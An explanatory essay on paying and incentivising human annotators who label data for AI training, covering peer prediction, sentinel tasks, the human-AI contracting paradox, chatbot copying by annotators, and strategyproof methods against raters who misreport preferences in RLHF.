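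Gao and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can solve the problem in general if it depends only on raters' reports and requires no advance knowledge of how careful judgments are distributed. Suppose raters' quick impressions follow the same statistical pattern as careful judgments. The company sees only the reports, so it must pay the same for both. Quick impressions take less effort, so every rater prefers the equilibrium in which everyone uses them. A company that knew careful raters agree 68% of the time could suspect two who always agree, but a noisier shortcut might also produce 68% agreement.

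The proof shows that shortcuts can pay better, but not that raters will converge on one. Annotators usually don't know who their peers are, but they may not need to communicate. Hurried people tend to rely on the same features, such as length and fluency, so they could begin to agree without planning to and find that it pays. This is especially serious for training data. When raters share a shortcut, peer prediction pays the most for the most harmful kind of carelessness, because a shared shortcut can reverse a ranking that random guessing would only blur.

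### Checking a few items against the truth

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted evaluator judge a random selection of items. A rater's pay for a checked item depends on whether she agrees with the evaluator. For every other item she receives a flat sum, whatever she or anyone else reports.

Suppose the trusted evaluator is always right and the company pays $3 times a rater's score on each checked item, with the same deduction for chance agreement. A careful rater scores an average of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on checked items, worth 90 cents each, while a rater using the uninformative shortcut averages zero. If the company checks one item in ten, the careful rater earns an average of 9 cents more per item, just enough to make up for her effort. With slightly more checks, careful work is her best choice whatever the other raters do, because their reports don't affect her pay.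 None of the pure peer-comparison rules guarantees as much.

Replacing flat pay on the unchecked items with peer scores makes the company's problem harder. If it uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's score at a scale of $0.50, raters who share the shortcut earn 25 cents on every unchecked item. The company then has to check about 24% of items before careful work by everyone pays better than the shortcut, and about 30% to persuade a single rater to abandon the shortcut while her peers keep using it.

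Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. Suppose that, with no checks and if honest rating took no effort, the shared shortcut would be an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty. Then combining checks with peer comparison takes at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as flat pay takes to make honesty each rater's best choice regardless of what others do. They show that this supposition holds for every applicable mechanism they knew of, under fairly mild assumptions about the shortcut and the scoring.

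Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale required, but left out the formal argument. The disagreement is partly about stakes. In the example above, a scale of $0.50 instead of $3 would require checks on 60% of items. Gao and colleagues treat rewards as free, which makes sense for grades or badges. A company that pays in dollars has to weigh the cost of the trusted evaluator against the extra pay annotators want for the risk of having their pay concentrated in a few high-stakes checks.

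The remedy fails if the trusted evaluator also uses the shortcut, or if the shortcut does nearly as well as careful judgment on the checked items. Golden questions have the second weakness too.

Peer comparison may still be worthwhile in two situations. The first is when a company has good reason to think that its raters will be honest if honesty is an equilibrium. Peer scores can then strengthen their incentive without using expert time. The second is when the company can arrange raters in layers, as de Alfaro and colleagues proposed in 2015. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and each lower layer is compared with the one above it. Raters in the second layer know that those in the first have reason to be honest, so they have reason to be honest too, and so on down. If the incentives in the top layer are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium, even though the trusted evaluators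 check only a few people. However, each rater has to know which layer she is in, and the arrangement treats raters differently depending on their layer.

### Preference labels

Each item in the examples so far has a true answer, but a preference label may not. If 80% of careful people prefer one of two chatbot answers, and the company shows the answers in random order, two careful raters still match 68% of the time and still score 0.18. If the split is 60–40, the score falls to 0.02, and the payment scale must be $4.50 to cover 9 cents of effort. Close calls also made careful people hard to distinguish from guessers when experts checked the labels, and a peer is a less reliable check than an expert.

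A rater who sincerely sides with the 20% minority on every item fares worse, matching her peers only 20% of the time and scoring −0.30. She could score zero by guessing, or +0.30 by reporting what she thinks most people like. This supports Coyne's warning against agreement bonuses when raters represent a divided public.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a mechanism for comparisons in which each rater needs to judge only one pair. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B. The company finds one peer who compared a third answer, C, with B, and another who compared C with A. If the rater prefers A to B, she earns a bonus if the first peer preferred C to B, and pays a penalty if the second preferred C to A. If she prefers B to A, she earns the bonus if the first peer preferred B to C, and pays the penalty if the second preferred A to C.

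The logic depends on people's preferences being roughly transitive. A rater who prefers A to B has learned that A is probably good and B probably bad, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. Suppose all six possible orders of A, B and C are equally likely to be the true one, and raters see each pair correctly 80% of the time. After preferring A, she expects a 56% chance that the peer comparing C with B favours C, and a 44% chance that the peer comparing C with A does. If a match is worth one point, an honest report scores 0.12 on average and a misreport scores −0.12.

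Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. Their proof covers a broad class of models, including the Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models. They also tested the mechanism on data about people's tastes in sushi and music. The data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly, but honesty still had the stronger incentive.

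The proof assumes that raters already hold a judgment, so it doesn't address effort. It also doesn't cover raters who coordinate on a visible feature of the answers, such as length, which is transitive too. If everyone picks the longer answer, a rater who finds A longer than B expects C to be longer than B with probability two thirds, and longer than A with probability one third. Picking the longer answer scores 0.33, again almost three times as much as honesty.

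Paying for plain agreement is more useful when raters rank several answers at once than the harmfulness example suggests. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay a rater according to the number of pairs that she and a peer put in the same order. Four answers make six pairs, so two rankings that differ only in the order of their middle two answers agree on five out of six. If raters have no reason in advance to expect any particular answer to be better, neither order of a pair is more likely beforehand. A rater who sees A as better than B should then expect a peer to agree more often than not, as plain agreement pay requires. The assumption that raters have no such expectations would fail if an annotator recognised one answer as the work of a stronger model.

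Under these conditions, if her peers are honest, a rater who ranks honestly is at least as likely to reach any given level of pay as she would be if she ranked dishonestly. Honesty therefore suits raters who dislike risk as well as those who care only about average pay. The guarantee also holds when raters differ in accuracy and when they know more than a ranking can express, such as exactly why one answer is poor. But honesty is the best-paid pattern overall only if raters can't coordinate using labels or other outside information about the items. Shuffling the answers stops raters from coordinating on the order shown, but they can still all rank by length. The company also has to pay for at least two rankings of the same answers, which *Carrot and Stick* avoids by using related pairs.

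Neither mechanism includes a rater's choice of how hard to work. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) propose a model of preference labelling that includes both effort and honesty and uses the assumptions developers make when training reward models. They define three properties a good mechanism should have. *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility* concerns equilibria in which raters report without looking at what they are rating. *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility* is a version of the requirement that honesty be a rater's best choice when others are honest. *Effort competitiveness* concerns how hard raters work.

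Manyika and colleagues introduce a mechanism called *Acyclic Peer Agreement*, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. They do not yet claim to have proved any of them, so the mechanism is still a research proposal that a company could not adopt with confidence. A proof would also have to deal with shortcuts that annotators share, such as picking the longer answer. An annotator who does this has looked at the item, if only barely, so ruling out reports made without looking might not rule her out.

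### Written comments and language models

Raters sometimes explain their choices in words, and two honest comments almost never match exactly. A company can still apply the idea behind peer prediction by using a language model to estimate the probability of a peer's comment, first without the rater's comment as input and then with it. The more the rater's comment raises that probability, the more she earns.

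Suppose the peer wrote that a medical answer gives the wrong dose. If the rater also mentions the dose, the model might raise the probability of the peer's comment from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. On a logarithmic scale, this twentyfold increase earns her ln 20, or about 3.0 points. If she writes only "clear and well organised", the probability hardly changes and she earns almost nothing.

Two people who merely summarise the answer would also predict each other's comments well. The company can reduce this problem by showing the model the answer, or a summary of it, before asking for either probability. A comment that repeats what anyone could see at a glance then adds little. This addresses the shared-shortcut objection directly, but only for cheap information that the company has thought to include. (Similar adjustments can allow for raters who use a chatbot, which the next section discusses.)

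Researchers have also begun to use peer-prediction scores to train and evaluate language models. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), several models judge outputs and are scored on how their judgments relate to one another's, without further training. Models may share mistakes just as people share shortcuts, particularly if they learned from similar data. If they do, high agreement between them is weak evidence of truth.

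### Experiments with human raters

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues count three studies in which participants reported truthfully under schemes of this general kind: an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), a survey of questionable research practices by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), and a study on countering bias in crowd work by Faltings and colleagues (2014). In another study, by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014), participants colluded on uninformative equilibria.

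Shaw, Horton and Chen's result is the most relevant to paid annotation. Workers performed significantly better under both the Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. The penalty helped even though it is a crude form of agreement pay, the rule with the worst theoretical properties. Perhaps the workers assumed that reading carefully was the easiest way to agree with strangers, and didn't look for a better strategy. Annotators who label similar items for weeks have much more time to find a better strategy.

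The most encouraging practical evidence is for checking some answers against a trusted source and paying a flat rate for the rest. Gao and colleagues report that such a system worked well for peer grading over three years of a large class. But students who expect to meet their instructors again may behave differently from anonymous online workers, and none of these studies involved preference labels for a chatbot. Nobody yet knows whether annotators whose pay depends on other annotators' answers would read more closely or just start choosing the longer answer.

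## What happens to annotators' effort when an AI drafts the answer?

Annotators now have a better shortcut than always choosing the longer answer, because an AI system can suggest an answer that is usually right. Sometimes the company supplies the suggestion through *pre-annotation*, in which a model fills in a label and the annotator confirms or corrects it. In other cases, the company wants the annotator's own judgment, but she pastes the item into a chatbot without telling anyone.

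Pre-annotation saves time, but it gives everyone who labels an item the same shortcut, which is to accept the suggested answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite earlier research in which annotators who saw suggestions made more systematic errors than those who worked without them. They also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion.

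### Why a better AI makes checking more expensive

Suppose the AI's suggestion is wrong with probability p. The annotator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also her chance of catching a wrong suggestion. Effort costs her the equivalent of e²/2 dollars, and the company pays her R dollars for each correct answer. An answer is correct if the AI was right or if she caught its mistake, so she expects to gain

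R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

As before, she works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it earned, which here is at e = Rp.

If the AI is wrong one time in ten, the company can get an effort of 0.5 from the annotator by paying her $5 per correct answer. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the company has to pay $50 per correct answer for the same effort, which still costs her only 12.5 cents. Nearly all of the $50 rewards her for answers the AI got right, because she would earn an average of $49.50 per item by accepting every suggestion and $49.75 by working at an effort of 0.5.

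Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox* in 2025. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their research, a company may sensibly respond by delaying the AI, dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI. The example shows how a less reliable AI could save the company money. Suppose the company needs 99.5% of its final answers to be right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the annotator has to catch 95% of the mistakes, which takes $9.50 per correct answer. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she has to catch only half of them, but that takes $50 per correct answer. An earlier model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) also implied that a firm that wants effort from its staff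 will tend to invest less in the AI's reliability.

The average cost is lower if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the AI that is wrong 1% of the time makes all its mistakes in a recognisable tenth of the items. Within that tenth it is wrong 10% of the time, so $5 per correct answer is enough there, and nobody needs to check the rest. The average cost falls from almost $50 an item to about 48 cents.

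Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, ask whether a cleverer pay rule could avoid the problem. They prove two results about the expected pay needed to keep effort above some fixed level. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers and the annotator doesn't mind risk, expected pay must be at least

C / p,

where C is a constant that depends on the effort wanted. For any other rule based on which answers are correct, expected pay must be at least

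μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)).

Here μ(w) is the value the annotator gets from w dollars, and μ⁻¹ converts value back into dollars. If every dollar is worth the same to her, this minimum doubles when p falls from 10% to 1%, much slower growth than under linear pay. The minimum grows faster if each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before. Either way it has no upper limit, which Yin and colleagues call *incentive collapse*. Their class of rules includes golden questions, random spot checks and, they argue, bonuses for agreeing with other annotators.

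Both results assume that the annotator knows the pay rule and the AI's error rate, that she puts the same effort into every item, and that more correct answers never reduce her pay. They also assume that pay cannot be negative. Otherwise, the company could pay $50 for each correct answer, charge $49.50 for each item, and end up paying an average of 25 cents per item. Few annotators would accept that, just as few would accept the entry fees discussed earlier.

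The proof of the second result requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate, but a company that knows its AI's error rate can design a rule for that rate. If p is 1%, it could pay $82 for a batch of 100 items when every answer is right, and nothing otherwise. The formulas then give an effort of 0.5 again, at an average cost of about 50 cents an item. However, the company has to know the right answer to all 100 items, and an annotator who works exactly as hard as the company wants still earns nothing on about 39% of her batches. If p fell to 0.1%, the batch would have to grow to about 1,000 items to keep pay this low. A better rule can therefore hold down pay, but as the AI's errors become rarer, the company has to verify more answers to find mistakes that reveal whether the annotator was checking.

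### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues propose including mistakes on purpose. A *sentinel task* is an item where the company knows the AI's suggestion is wrong, because it altered the suggestion or chose an item the AI gets wrong. The annotator earns a bonus for correcting the suggestion. An ordinary golden question doesn't show whether annotators check suggestions in pre-annotation, because someone who accepts a correct suggestion without looking passes it.

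Suppose 5% of items are sentinels and each correction earns $10. The annotator expects to gain

0.05 × 10 × e − e²/2,

so she chooses e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or 25 cents an item. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the calculation, so a better AI doesn't make her effort more expensive. In general, if a share ρ of items are sentinels and the bonus is b, she chooses the effort at which

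ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ is the rate at which effort improves her chance of catching a mistake, and c′ is the rate at which it adds to her cost.

A sentinel rate of 1% with a $50 bonus would produce the same effort if she didn't mind risk. Fewer of her answers would go to items whose labels the company already has, but a batch of 100 would contain only one sentinel on average. Yin and colleagues also work out the best bonus for a company that wants to estimate an average as precisely as possible on a fixed budget. With the simple cost formula used here and a given sentinel rate, the company should spend as much on bonuses as on fixed pay. The $10 bonus is therefore best if the company also pays a fixed 25 cents an item.

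Like golden questions, sentinels fail if annotators can recognise all of them before checking. If annotators can recognise only some, the incentive is weaker but doesn't disappear. Suppose an annotator can spot half of the sentinels at a glance. She always corrects those and collects the bonus. Only about 2.6% of the remaining items are sentinels, so her effort on those items falls to 0.26. The company sees her correct 63% of all sentinels and pays more in bonuses than before, although she catches only about a quarter of the AI's real mistakes.

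The most convincing sentinels are mistakes that the AI really made and annotators corrected in the past, but these include only mistakes somebody noticed. Altered suggestions are easier to produce in large numbers, but they can look artificial and can teach annotators to look for the wrong thing. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, described below, people caught 82% of suggestions with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which figures counted. A company that relied on wrong digits as sentinels would be paying annotators to proofread, and they might give the rules less attention.

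Each sentinel also needs a trusted answer and a plausible mistake. If one costs $2 to prepare and the company uses it once, making 5% of items sentinels adds 10 cents to the average cost of an item. Reusing sentinels would lower this cost but give annotators more chances to recognise them.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme in two simulations, one using a Pew survey to estimate approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election, and the other using data on proteins. A method that combined sentinels with a rule for choosing which items to label cost about 80% less than the comparison methods for the same precision on the survey data, and about 70% less on the protein data. Its estimates were still more precise than theirs when annotators underestimated the chance that an item was a sentinel by a fifth, and when they responded to bonuses only 25–75% as strongly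 as the design assumed.

All the annotators were simulated, and they followed the same effort formulas the researchers used to design the bonuses. The comparison methods also had to pay for an effort of 0.8, while the new method could set its own level, which may explain part of the saving. The simulations show that the scheme works if people behave roughly as modeled, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

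### When is checking still worth buying?

Sentinels keep the price of effort constant as the AI improves, but the annotator finds fewer real mistakes for the same money. The table, calculated from the formulas above, compares the two ways of paying for an effort of 0.5.

| AI's error rate | Average pay per item, rewarding correct answers | Average sentinel bonus per item | Sentinel bonuses paid per real mistake caught |
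|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.75 | $0.25 | $5 |
| 1% | $49.75 | $0.25 | $53 |
| 0.1% | $499.75 | $0.25 | $526 |

A company with an AI that errs 1% of the time should therefore buy this checking only if an undetected mistake would cost it more than $53 plus the cost of preparing sentinels and the annotator's fixed pay. A mistake in a medical record probably would cost that much, but one wrong training label among 100,000 is less likely to, because scattered errors do little harm to a reward model. The AI's mistakes may not be scattered, though. If it always prefers confident answers, even a small error rate could teach the reward model the same preference.

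For preference labels, p is the chance that the AI's choice differs from the one an annotator would make after reading both answers. It can't be tiny for close comparisons, because careful people disagree about them. Close comparisons also make the worst sentinels, since neither choice is clearly wrong. A company could use sentinels to check whether annotators read the easy comparisons, but it would have to assume they take similar care over the close ones.

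### Experiments on pay and reliance on AI advice

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested value that the researchers had written but attributed to an AI, and said whether the value was correct. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the suggested values were wrong.

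Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. Offering the bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from it, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach. They also suggest that people were already trying hard and that the task was difficult. The experiment doesn't test incentive collapse, because more than half of the suggestions were wrong and anyone who checked would soon find a mistake.

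The researchers also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Some participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right value. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more mistakes but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but it was no different after adjusting for other factors. Still, the result suggests that a company should make it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it.

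Seeing mistakes early didn't make people more watchful. Participants who first saw three wrong suggestions did about as well on the rest as those who first saw three correct ones. If annotators behave the same way, any benefit from sentinels will have to come from the bonus, since seeing a few mistakes won't put people on guard. Attitudes towards AI mattered more than the bonus or the early suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than people who liked it.

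*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simple model of a person who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. If a correct answer earns her 6 pence and she values the effort of working it out at 1 penny, she does best to accept any suggestion that is at most 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, less likely to be right than her own answer. For example, if she would be right 80% of the time, she should accept suggestions from an AI that is right 64% of the time. She does this because the extra accuracy is worth less than a penny to her, not because she overestimates the AI.

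To test whether pay could change this, they gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose either to accept the answer or to classify the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had classified the photograph themselves when the AI had low confidence.

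| Pay scheme | AI answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same pay either way | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for own answer on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Pay clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but its effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report both accuracy differences as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would not be significant in an ordinary test with 60 people in a group. Their method of weighting participants seems to explain the discrepancy. The targeted bonus looked more useful on photographs where people tend to outperform the AI. Accuracy on those rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, though that difference might not be significant in an ordinary test either.

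Many participants who earned a bonus on every photograph chose to classify it themselves and then gave the AI's answer. The rate of such matches was 45.4%, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these people must have reached the same answer honestly, but others said they had taken the extra step to collect the bonus. A sentinel bonus is harder to collect this way because it pays only when the AI's answer is wrong.

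The contracting paradox is about how good the AI is, which neither experiment varied. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of a study that did, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. That fits the theory, but a brief second-hand account is weak evidence.

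### When annotators consult a chatbot unasked

A company that wants an annotator's own judgment gains nothing if she copies a chatbot's label, because it could have bought that label directly for much less. It can't plant wrong suggestions to catch copying if it doesn't control the chatbot. It could add items that chatbots get wrong, but Yin and colleagues point out that this may distort the mix of items in the data. The list would presumably also need updating with every new model.

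In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to write summaries. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite this figure as evidence that the practice is out of control. The figure is a poor guide to preference labelling today, because chatbots have improved greatly since then and choosing between two answers is a different job from writing a summary. Copying from a model is also harder to detect in preference labels, because a choice of A or B leaves no text to analyse. The laboratory experiment mentioned earlier suggests that performance pay may make the problem worse.

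Peer prediction doesn't solve this problem in its basic form, because a chatbot is another shared shortcut. In the earlier example, half of the items are harmful, and careful annotators, who are right 80% of the time, score 0.18. If two annotators instead copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same item, they score 0.50.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues propose that the company ask a chatbot the same questions, sort the items by its answers, and measure agreement beyond chance separately within each group. Among the items that the chatbot called harmful, two copiers agree on every item they share, but their answers also match across items they don't share, so they score zero. Two careful annotators still score 0.15, because they can tell which of these items the chatbot got wrong. Annotators earn points when their answers have information in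 common that the chatbot's answers don't contain, and they don't lose points just for agreeing with the chatbot.

This works only if the company's chatbot makes much the same mistakes as the one the annotators use. Suppose the company's chatbot in the example is also right 70% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to those of the annotators' chatbot. The copiers then score 0.49, more than three times as much as careful annotators. Real chatbots share many of their mistakes, so the copiers' true score should lie between 0.49 and what they would score if both chatbots made identical mistakes.

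Zhang and colleagues examined this with five language models, social media comments labelled for toxicity by people, and 10,461 preference comparisons. Sorting by one sample of a model's answers reduced the remaining agreement between other samples but didn't eliminate it. When the company's answers and the copied ones came from the same model, though, people's answers still shared more information with each other than with the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is enough to make careful work pay best against what they call *naive* cheating, where an annotator judges some items herself and copies or guesses on the rest. It isn't enough against someone who judges an item and then blends her answer with the chatbot's, for example by reporting harm if either of them sees it.

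They also tested how well the score identifies cheats by replacing some annotators in the data with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the preference comparisons, a randomly chosen real annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under the older peer score. On the toxicity labels, the advantage was only one or two percentage points. Older methods often did better when nobody copied a chatbot.

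An 85% success rate may be good enough for deciding whose work to inspect, but docking pay on that basis would be harsh, since a real annotator would still score lower than a cheat in about 15% of such comparisons. The true rate could be higher, because some of the "real" annotators may have cheated too. For written feedback, Zhang and colleagues suggest using GPT-4 to turn each comment into a list of 19 numbers before scoring it, though they call this extension heuristic.

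Even where the condition holds, the score has its own version of the contracting paradox. If careful annotators are always right and the chatbot errs with probability p, the formula for agreement beyond chance gives them

2p(1 − p)

within each group. At an error rate of 10% they score 0.18, so the company can cover 9 cents' worth of effort by paying $0.50 a point. At 1% they score about 0.02, and it has to pay about $4.55 a point. Copying still earns nothing on average, but careful annotators now have very little to add to what the chatbot already knows, and the company has to pay more for each point to make that small addition worth their effort.

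## What if raters care about what the model learns?

A dishonest label, unlike a careless one, comes from a rater who has done the work but wants to steer the trained model. How much she can gain by lying depends on how the developer combines her labels with everyone else's.

Suppose three raters are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideal settings are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to her own. The table shows the result when the first two report their ideals honestly.

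| Third rater's report | Average of the three | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the developer averages the reports, the third rater gains by claiming to want 1.0. A report of 1.3 would bring the average to exactly 0.7, but the scale stops at 1. If the developer takes the median (the middle report), she gains nothing by exaggerating. Any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.5 moves it away from her ideal.

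A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Here the median is strategyproof and the average is not. If the first rater counters the third rater's exaggeration by reporting 0, the average returns to 0.5, but the developer sees reports of 0, 0.5 and 1 and thinks the raters disagree much more than they do.

### Steering a model through preference labels

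In RLHF, raters choose between answers and never report a setting directly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and three colleagues, studies how they could still steer the result. Each rater attaches a weight to every feature of an answer, such as brevity or warmth, and her score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with her true scores. A strategic rater invents different weights and labels as if they were hers. The developer estimates everyone's weights and picks the way of answering with the highest total score, which economists call *welfare*.

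One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. The chatbot can adopt a balanced style, which scores ½ on each feature, or a curt style, which scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced style wins with a total score of 1 against ¾, and the first rater gets ½.

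Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her reported score for the balanced style falls to zero, so the curt style wins by ¾ to ½. She gets ¾ instead of ½, and the second rater gets nothing. To tell this lie, she only has to favour the colder answer whenever two answers differ in warmth. If she were honest, she would choose between them at random.

A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that picks whatever is best for the least satisfied rater. A rater can get the balanced style rejected by pretending to hate it.

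In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the model much worse for everyone else. Suppose 99 of 100 raters want accurate answers, but each gives accuracy only 1/99 of the greatest weight the method allows. The last rater wants a brand mentioned, but the only style that mentions it is flowery and inaccurate, and the mention is faint. None of the raters cares about flowery prose, but she claims to, and gives it the greatest weight allowed. Her claim can narrowly outweigh the other 99 raters combined. The model then writes flowery, inaccurate answers, and she gains only a faint mention of the brand.

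This works only because the others care so little. If each of them gave accuracy a tenth of the weight she does, together they would outweigh her about ten to one.

### The price of a strategyproof method

A developer might respond by insisting on a strategyproof method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method can produce as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare when there are k raters.

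Their proof uses the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, a result about voting from the 1970s. It applies to elections with at least three possible winners, where voters may rank the candidates in any order and the voting rule involves no chance. In these elections, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by treating each candidate in an election as a way for the chatbot to answer. Each rater gives her favourite a value of 1, her second choice a value just below 1, and everything else a value close to 0. A strategyproof training method then acts as a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow one particular rater or choose between only two ways of answering.

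A method that always follows one rater, or that only ever chooses between two styles, can pick a style the raters as a group value far less than another. Suppose there are ten raters and the method always follows the first. She ranks style X first and style Y second, while the other nine rank Y first and X last. The method picks X, which is worth 1 in total across the raters, even though Y is worth almost 10. If a method only ever chooses between two styles, all ten raters may want a third, and they then get almost no value from the one it picks.

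Adding chance doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite style, but all rank the same neutral style a close second. Summed over the raters, the neutral style is worth almost 10 and each favourite about 1. A lottery that picks one rater and uses her favourite will never produce the neutral style.

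With 100 raters, the guarantee falls to 1% of the best possible welfare. But this worst case depends on raters wanting very different things. If nearly everyone wants clear and accurate answers, following any one rater's preferences would do almost as well as the best compromise.

### The pessimistic median

To escape the theorem, one has to limit what raters can want or what the model can do. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this with a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.)

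The developer estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, there is a range of possible medians. The method is pessimistic because the developer judges each possible model by its worst score within that range and picks the model whose worst score is highest.

The method needs one strong assumption, that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's average behaviour independently of the others. The best model then has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of those with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so a rater who likes warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because her weight is already positive. Pretending to dislike warmth can only make the result worse for her.

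The guarantee can fail when features are linked, as they are in the balanced and curt styles. Suppose three raters have these weights:

| Rater | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 |

The median weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so the balanced style wins by 0.45 to 0.375. The first rater slightly prefers the curt style, which she values at 0.75, against 0.70 for the balanced one. If she claims that warmth means nothing to her, the median weight on warmth falls to zero and the curt style wins. Features of real answers are often linked, since a fuller explanation is longer and a more careful one tends to contain more caveats, so the assumption is a serious restriction for chatbots.

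Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by misreporting is of the order of

κ × √(d/n),

where n is the number of comparisons she makes, d is the number of features, and κ is larger when her comparisons are a poor test of some of the ways the model might behave. She can't change κ herself, because the developer chooses which pairs she sees. With four times as many comparisons, the limit halves.

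A rater still has some incentive to lie because the developer has to estimate her weights from noisy labels. If she likes warmth only a little, the estimated weight on warmth may come out negative by chance. She can make that error less likely by overstating how much she likes it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how far the model falls short of the best possible welfare. Leaving out constants and differences in how well the comparisons cover the model's behaviour, the shortfall is at most of the order of

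√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term steady, a developer that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many labels in total. Since the formula gives an upper limit, the method may need fewer labels in practice.

The first term also seems to depend on people's tastes being roughly symmetrical, because the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of raters grows. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −0.1 on warmth and 40% have a weight of 1. However many raters there are, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The method would then make the model as cold as possible, even though the people who want warmth care ten times as much.

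### Why ordinary RLHF can come close to being strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about the usual method, which fits one set of weights to everyone's pooled labels. They also assume that raters' scores add up across features and that people ask the finished model the same mix of questions that raters labelled. They prove that the model then affects each person's welfare, on average, as if it answered each question by copying the choice of a randomly drawn rater.

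Suppose 60 of 100 raters always choose a formal answer and 40 always choose a casual one. The trained model answers formally 60% of the time. A rater who lies about her preference moves that figure one point away from what she wants, and she has no way to get more than one vote, so her best choice is to answer honestly.

When each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every question, this amounts to a *random dictatorship*, in which a lottery picks one rater and she gets what she wants. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a rater's report only counts when she is picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that honesty is also best if the model settles each question separately by any vote in which extra support for an answer never hurts that answer.

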